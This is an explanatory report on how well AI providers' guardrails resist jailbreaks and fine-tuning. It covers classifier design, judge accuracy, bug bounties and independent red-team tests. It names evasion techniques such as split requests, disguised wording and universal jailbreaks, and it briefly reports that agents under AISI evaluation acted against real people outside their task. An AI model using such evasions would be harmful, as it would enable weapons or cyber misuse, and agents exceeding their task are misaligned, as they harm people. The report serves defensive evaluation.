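# Model provider guardrails: how well they resist jailbreaks, and how fine-tuning weakens refusals

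## What provider guardrails are and how their failures are measured

Provider guardrails are the measures an AI company takes to stop people from using its models to do harm, such as creating malware or biological weapons or committing fraud. The provider is the company that trains a model and offers it to others, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a bank with a customer chatbot. When someone asks for something dangerous, a working guardrail usually results in a refusal, either a polite reply declining the request or an error message.

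Deployers rely on guardrails they did not build and mostly cannot inspect. Whether this is sensible depends partly on how well the guardrails resist people trying to bypass them, and partly on whether they still work after someone fine-tunes the model.

### The layers

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not, so before anyone uses it, providers train it again on demonstrations and human ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for a bomb, the model learns to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human approval "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour". Providers also train models on examples of known attacks, but attackers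 keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user, and can block either. It works independently of the main model, so a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse still has to get past the classifier.

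Access limits determine who may use which of a model's abilities. A provider can verify identities, reserve some abilities for vetted customers, or close an account. This layer often interacts with the classifiers. In a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it expected to block penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) until it could better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

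Monitoring after the fact means searching records of past use for signs of abuse. It can't stop the answer that revealed the abuse, but it can stop later ones. It also affects researchers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how testers score attacks, left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Monitoring can still miss abuse. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations.

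How many of these layers stay in force depends on where the model runs.

| Layer | Used through the provider's service | Fine-tuned on the provider's service | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In force | Present, but may weaken | Present, but anyone can train it away |
| Safety classifiers | In force | Provider can still run them | Gone, unless the deployer runs its own |
| Access limits | In force | In force; provider can also screen the training data | Gone once the download is open to all |
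| Monitoring | In force | In force | Gone |

On the provider's service, every request passes through the provider's machines, so all four layers can apply. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training the finished model further on their own data. The provider runs the resulting version and can still filter and monitor it. Screening the training data is difficult because harmful data can be disguised, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists detecting such data reliably as an unsolved problem.

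An open-weight model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into an answer, anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after release. A provider can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can switch it off. Tse and colleagues still think publishing one is worthwhile, because it prevents accidents and gives deployers something to build on. The provider also cannot recall the model, and a repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it. Some providers therefore release in stages. The provider of GLM-5.3 gave access first to vetted security partners, then more broadly through its own service, and released the full weights last.

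*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting downloads is misdirected, since fine-tuning can also strip refusals from hosted models. That is correct for refusal training, but the other three layers still make a difference because a provider keeps them around a hosted model and loses them when the model is downloaded.

### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails without changing its weights. The provider can respond by retraining the model or by training its classifiers to detect the jailbreak, and every user of the hosted service then gets the fix.

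Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests. Breadth matters because causing serious harm tends to take several steps, and Anthropic points out that a broader jailbreak is more likely to work for all of them.

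Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects persist in that version of the model and appear in its answers to ordinary prompts. Tse and colleagues count it as an accident risk when benign fine-tuning, on data that contains nothing harmful, erodes a model's safeguards. A drop in how reliably a changed model refuses is called refusal degradation. Deployers can cause it unintentionally by training a model on their own customer-service transcripts.

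Supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, trains on example requests paired with the desired answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method can be done with less computation by using low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition. The adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of the model's weights, W, and the model runs on W + BA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million. Freezing the original weights does not guarantee that refusals survive, because the model uses the sum to produce its answers.

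### How testers score an attack

Testers usually measure guardrail failures by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. They apply the attack to each request, collect the answers and decide which ones count as successful attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this last step as a function called the judge, which takes a request and an answer and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. In the simplest case, the attack success rate is the average of these scores.

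The list of test requests can include some that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 "harmful" requests from a large earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found, among others, a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity. A high success rate on requests like these is weak evidence of danger.

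The bigger problem is how studies judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was rambling or nonsense. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that sending unchanged harmful requests over and over seemed to succeed 100% of the time under a refusal-phrase check, but 50% of the time when an AI judge read the answers and 42% in the researchers' own informal reading.

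An AI judge is a language model that receives the request, the answer and written scoring instructions. Mu (2026) describes several in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. StrongReject gives refusals a score of zero. It rates other answers on how specific and how convincing they are, then combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. JADES breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, grades the answer on each and adds up the grades. HarmBench uses a classifier trained for the task instead of a general-purpose model. On 400 answers labelled by people, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%.

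*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found much lower accuracy, on average barely better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, which scored 88.3% for Mu, dropped to 45% on one combination of model and attack. Part of the gap arises because the *Coin Flip* team labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to get right. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Mu's leading judges also did well on a second set without refusals. The attacks, target models and judges also differed between the studies. These results suggest that a judge's accuracy on one set of answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and that testers should check it against human labels each time.

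Chouldechova and colleagues show how the errors feed through. On average,

measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)).

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look clearly safer. If both systems answer harmfully half the time, a judge could be 80% accurate on each but make different errors. On the first, it might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 30% of harmless ones, giving a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it might catch 76% and wrongly flag 16%, giving a measured rate of 46%. For a well-defended model, the wrongly flagged answers matter most because nearly all its answers are harmless. A judge that flags 5% of harmless answers would report a 5% attack success rate for a model that never answered harmfully.

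Attack success rate also doesn't measure usefulness, since a system that blocked every request would score zero. It therefore needs to be read alongside the false positive rate, which measures how often a guardrail blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as a precaution, and the company calls this band of requests a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

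### Two calculations

A guardrail that stops 99% of attempts may still fail against an attacker who uses a script to keep trying. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 63% for 100 tries and 98% for 392, the number in one published attack that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. An average of 1% could mean that each request on the list succeeds once in a hundred tries. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case 100 tries break no more requests than one. Real systems lie somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as varying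 between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. Under that model, the share of requests still unbroken after a large number of tries, N, shrinks roughly as N^(−α), far more slowly than the simple formula predicts. A small α means that many requests are close to unbreakable. Using 100 tries per request, the paper's method could forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries to within about two percentage points on average, compared with twelve for a simpler method. The paper also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

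Repeated jailbreak attempts may not be independent, which can make later attempts more or less likely to succeed. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts do better. Monitoring has the opposite effect, because closing the attacker's account ends the attempts. Judges can also misjudge any attempt, so false positives accumulate along with real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that in one comparison, the attack that relied on mass repetition had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors.

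If a deployer sends 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the model would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05, so the test cannot rule it out at the usual 95% confidence. This is the same failure rate that gave the patient attacker a 63% chance of success. In general, after n tests without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

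The rule of three holds only if the tests are a random sample of what the system will face, but attackers look for weak spots. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on some models, but says this result is "not a certificate of safety", only evidence about the attacks it ran. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten independent tests than to 300. If the judge misses harmful answers, a run with failures can appear to have none. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

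### What auditors mean by a control

Companies that rely on guardrails often list them in a risk register as a "control". In security and audit, the word has a fairly strict meaning: a measure with a stated aim, an owner, and records showing that it works. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, covers the auditing of controls over financial reporting in its standard *AS 2201*. The standard's central distinction applies well to guardrails, although it was not written with AI in mind.

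An auditor judges a control's design by asking whether it would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. Whether the control actually operates that way needs separate evidence. For example, a locked door is a sound design for keeping people out of a storeroom, but the auditor would have to check the records to find out whether anyone locked it in March.

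The PCAOB ranks evidence about a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. A provider's assurance that its model refuses dangerous requests is the weakest kind of evidence by that ranking, and a deployer's own test of the live system is among the strongest. Higher risk requires more evidence, and testing over a longer period provides more evidence than testing over a short one.

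Under the PCAOB's rules, however, a control can count as effective even if it sometimes does not work as intended, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. Neither one successful jailbreak nor 300 refusals is therefore enough to show whether a guardrail is an effective control. That depends on how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and whether anyone would notice them.

Guardrails fit the audit model least well when they change. Auditors normally consider automated controls less risky than manual ones, provided the company controls the software behind them. A deployer doesn't control a hosted model, and Anthropic states that its classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) requires managers at federal agencies to document how they identify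 and respond to risks from significant changes. For a deployer, such changes would include a new model version from the provider and the deployer's own decision to fine-tune.

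## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, 2025–2026

Constitutional classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic trains from a written list of rules called a constitution. The company first built them to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It published the method in January 2025 and a redesigned version a year later, each time with results from people it had paid to attack the system.

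### How Anthropic builds them

The rules are in ordinary English and cover what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which the rules block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The list of permitted topics is meant to stop the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

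Anthropic then uses a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, to turn the rules into training examples, because an ordinary Claude would decline to write the harmful ones. The model writes requests for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic also paraphrases the examples, translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors so that the training data includes plenty of ordinary use.

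In the 2025 design, the team fine-tuned two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model generates it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a threshold.

That estimate is hard to train, because each example has one label for the whole answer even though its opening may be harmless. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

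L = λ·L_text + Σ loss(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p_t is the estimate after t tokens, the loss is large when a confident estimate is wrong, and L_text is a small term that keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text. At the start of training, p_t is the score at token t alone. It gradually becomes the highest score so far, which matches real use, where one high score is enough to end the answer.

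The team chose the thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Changing what the classifiers block means editing the rules and repeating the process. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such revision, which led to about 85% fewer biology requests being diverted to a weaker model.

### The 2025 results

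For its main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic gave them ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant technical detail as an answer from a model without guardrails. Anthropic estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,200–7,400). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

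Many of these partial successes exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that scored points because they were very long. One report appeared to answer everything, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked as designed, so an auditor would call this a failure of operation.

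The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer list of permitted topics, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% with refusal training alone and 4.4% with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The prototype, not this second version, withstood the bug bounty, although the bounty result is often quoted next to these figures.

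In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them on a live service. But the largest prize was $20,000, and a well-funded attacker could spend far more.

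Partial protection may still be very useful if causing harm takes many steps. If a process needs ten detailed answers and each has a 60% chance of getting through, all ten get through only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative, and take the 60% from their most successful participant. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and a determined person could find the missing answers elsewhere.

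### The 2026 redesign

The first version was vulnerable partly because its input and output classifiers worked separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, which the input classifier missed. They could also get the answer in disguised wording, which looked harmless to an output classifier that didn't have access to the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

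The team first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, and dropped the separate output classifier. This increased the compute needed for screening by half. To reduce it, they added a first classifier that needs less compute, screens every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags only trigger a second check.

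The last step was to replace the cheap classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing each token. The probe computes

p = σ(W·a + b),

where a is the list of activations, W holds one learned weight for each, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so this costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Training averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off the probe.

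The finished system uses the probe to send about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two ordinary classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each stage with another bug bounty. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

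| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Live requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, with cheap classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage, with probe (final) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the main model, down from 23.7%.

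The saving in compute is large and well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were no stronger than the first one in the table, and every attempt had the same chance of success, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the bounty partway through. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system with the lightweight classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty had found none for that system, so finding none for its successor is weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears.

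The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which measured refusals per conversation, while the 2026 paper measured them per request. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about a third.

### What the classifiers cover

Both papers tested classifiers for weapons of mass destruction only. Anthropic has since built others for cybersecurity, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also had safeguards against use in developing frontier AI models. Anthropic at first hid these from users, then apologised and made them visible. Broader coverage blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because it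 is an upper limit, a session can contain many requests, and the 0.05% is for a narrower classifier.

Many harms fall outside these classifiers. The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, scams without malware, or most financial crime, although Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the activities on its out-of-scope list. For child safety, self-harm and election integrity, the company tests how the model itself responds, and deployers depend more on its refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that in these areas the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a product adds before the user's messages, improved its behaviour on claude.ai. A deployer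 that writes its own system prompt may not get the same improvement.

### Why a second system helps, and when both fail

Sharma and colleagues compared the layers of defense on a sample of prompts from their bug bounty. A model with no refusal training answered about 16% of them harmfully. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because participants had changed the questions so much that even an unguarded model often gave nothing useful. In this sample and in the test with 10,000 prompts, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past refusal training.

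One reason is that refusal training competes with everything else the main model has learned, including following instructions and playing roles, and a jailbreak can exploit those abilities. A classifier produces only a score, so a story or a false claim of authority is less effective against it. An output classifier also checks the answer itself, however the attacker obtained it. To succeed, an attacker has to get the main model to comply, keep the classifier from flagging the exchange, and still get an answer clear enough to use.

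Fine-tuning the main model leaves a separate classifier unchanged. A probe is more exposed, because fine-tuning can change the activations it reads.

Refusal training and the classifiers can fail on the same attacks, so together they may stop fewer attacks than their separate failure rates suggest. With refusal training missing 14% of attacks and a classifier missing 5%, only 0.7% would get past both if the layers failed independently. But the classifiers are themselves language models, often fine-tuned from smaller Claude models, and they learn from examples that another language model wrote, so a disguise that is new to one layer may well be new to the other. Both can also miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking questions. Neither helps much with a harm that Anthropic left out of both the rules and the refusal training.

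### Looking across many requests

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated attacks usually involve many attempts, so a provider shouldn't judge each exchange only in isolation. An account that keeps setting off the classifiers is suspicious even if every attempt fails. Anthropic had suggested watching for such users after its 2025 challenge. By May 2025 it was also running more powerful classifiers offline, on past traffic, to look for jailbreaks without delaying answers.

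A newer method has the model review its own conversations. After each reply, a short hidden instruction prompts Claude to state whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that on Fable 5 the method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, it would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. That is too many to block automatically, but the flags are useful for deciding what to review. The 94% measures agreement with another AI system, so it doesn't count misuse that both missed. A jailbreak that misleads the model while it answers might also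 mislead it when it reviews the answer. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

Detecting misuse spread over many requests requires records, but some companies pay for a service on the condition that the provider keeps none. For these customers, Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, it looks for this kind of misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer also carries out any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, so the deployer takes on part of the monitoring.

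## Independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

Most of the evidence about Anthropic's classifiers comes from tests that Anthropic designed and paid for. AISI and FAR.AI have each tested models from several providers. AISI works with the companies, often before a release, and did not name the models in its main public account of their guardrails. FAR.AI names the finished products it tests and attacks them through the interface that paying customers use.

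### AISI's tests over time

AISI has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose guardrails they attacked. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails.

AISI measures resistance by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. In two tests on biological misuse, one model took 10 minutes to jailbreak because an already public attack still worked. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, and the tester had to develop a new attack.

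This roughly 40-fold rise compares two models in one of the best-defended domains, so it isn't an industry average. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, called expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill and on which attacks they already know. It also measures only the time needed to find a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes one, other attackers may need only minutes to use it, until the provider fixes it.

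Times also vary widely within a single model. Davies described one that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Deployers therefore can't assume that a model with a strong result for biology also resists requests to help with fraud. Across providers, recent models took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

AISI found that more capable models were slightly better at resisting jailbreaks, although some people had expected such models to recognise harmful requests and resist attacks without much extra work. It used data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, and compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well the model resisted the competitors' attacks. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in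 resistance (R² = 0.097).

That is fairly good evidence against capability as the main cause, but it doesn't measure effort. AISI bases its conclusion that effort matters most on its work with the companies. The large improvements followed new classifiers, new kinds of refusal training and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on observing a few companies, not on comparing how much each one spent. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands disguised text that a weaker classifier cannot.

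Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break, according to Davies. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98–100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked without changes. These attackers used prompts without changing the weights, so the result reflects weak refusal training more than the risks of releasing weights.

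Weak guardrails on open models also limit what strong guardrails on closed ones can achieve. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If an attacker can wait half a year and download an open model with similar abilities, the closed model's guardrails mainly delay misuse. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new abilities to fix weaknesses and governments can prepare.

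### AISI's 2026 results

In 2026 AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

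OpenAI put more effort into testing its next model, GPT-5.6. It reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security site Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones, so fixing individual jailbreaks doesn't show that the underlying weakness is fixed.

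AISI needs the providers' cooperation to test models before launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI also paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after AI agents under test acted against real people, outside their assigned task. By October it had resumed most of its evaluations, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

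### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI can test a released model without the provider's help. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The team collected 67 attack components, mostly by adapting ideas from public sources. These can combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The team ran the same attacks against every model.

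The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half of the requests, which outside experts reviewed, asked for technical information with little legitimate use. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly. The team also sent each request ten times without an attack. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each gave harmful answers to only one request, and Grok did so for 15. The guardrails could therefore stop nearly all the requests in plain form, and the comparison measured whether they still did so under attack.

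Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million tests, so the team filtered the attacks in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as universal if it also worked on at least three quarters of all 72 requests. The filter should lose few strong attacks, since one that works 75% of the time would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

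| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal against Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. A provider can therefore use even random attacks to find where its guardrails are weak.

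The technical report does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the $58 attack on Grok works in every domain. The report counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes in just one domain, and none passed for biology on Grok 4.5.

Biology was the best-defended domain, as in AISI's tests. Random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Google and SpaceXAI also blocked requests before the model replied most often in biology. With no attack applied, these blocks stopped at least 97% of biology requests to Gemini and more than 80% of those to Grok, but no explosives or cybersecurity requests to either. Fable 5's blocks stopped every request in all five domains. This suggests that separate filters explain much of the difference between models. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted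 the chemical attacks even though OpenAI blocked fewer than 3% of the plain chemical requests in advance.

The results for successive models support AISI's view that resistance depends on specific work by the provider. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. The expert found none at all on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models from the stronger providers.

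### Estimating a cost when nothing was found

For Grok and Gemini, the headline cost is the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. Random attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI used the rule of three instead. If 1,000 random attacks produce no universal jailbreak, the true share could still be about three in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker picking from the same collection would need about 333 attacks, on average, to find one. If each attack cost a hypothetical $40 to test, the search would cost about $13,000.

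Timm and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack.

They also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one idea give an attacker fewer real chances than ten different ideas. The number of attempts needed to test each attack depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. Telling a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time takes about 103 attempts, if the attacker accepts a 5% chance of approving the weaker one and a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one.

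The resulting minimum of $14,200 depends heavily on how much testing FAR.AI did. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which the team found nothing, including biology on Grok. If the team had run twice as many random attacks on the same models and still found nothing, the minimum would have roughly doubled. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or how far either exceeds the minimum.

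FAR.AI says with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That claim is too strong, because the formula estimates average spending and some attackers would spend less. If three in 1,000 attacks were universal, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tried, for less than a third of the average cost.

The often-quoted hundredfold difference between models also compares a simple average for the weaker models with the statistical minimum for the stronger ones. With the detailed formula for all four, an attacker who first screens each attack on eight requests would spend $102–206 per domain on Grok and $307–581 on Gemini, excluding biology. Without screening, the costs rise to $719–954 for Grok and about $1,900–6,200 for Gemini. The ranking stays the same, but the smallest gap between Gemini and the $14,200 minimum shrinks from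 about 24-fold to about twofold.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour, mainly because running them on so many requests would be expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The automated method that AISI reported in February 2026 is an adaptive attack.

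The GPT-5.5 results show how much the choice of attack can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model, while AISI's experts had found one in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's test, so the two teams may have faced different defences. But six hours of an expert's time at a hypothetical $200 an hour would cost $1,200, far below FAR.AI's minimum cost for a model with no universal jailbreak. That minimum assumes an attacker who picks at random from FAR.AI's collection of attacks, and a skilled attacker could succeed for much less.

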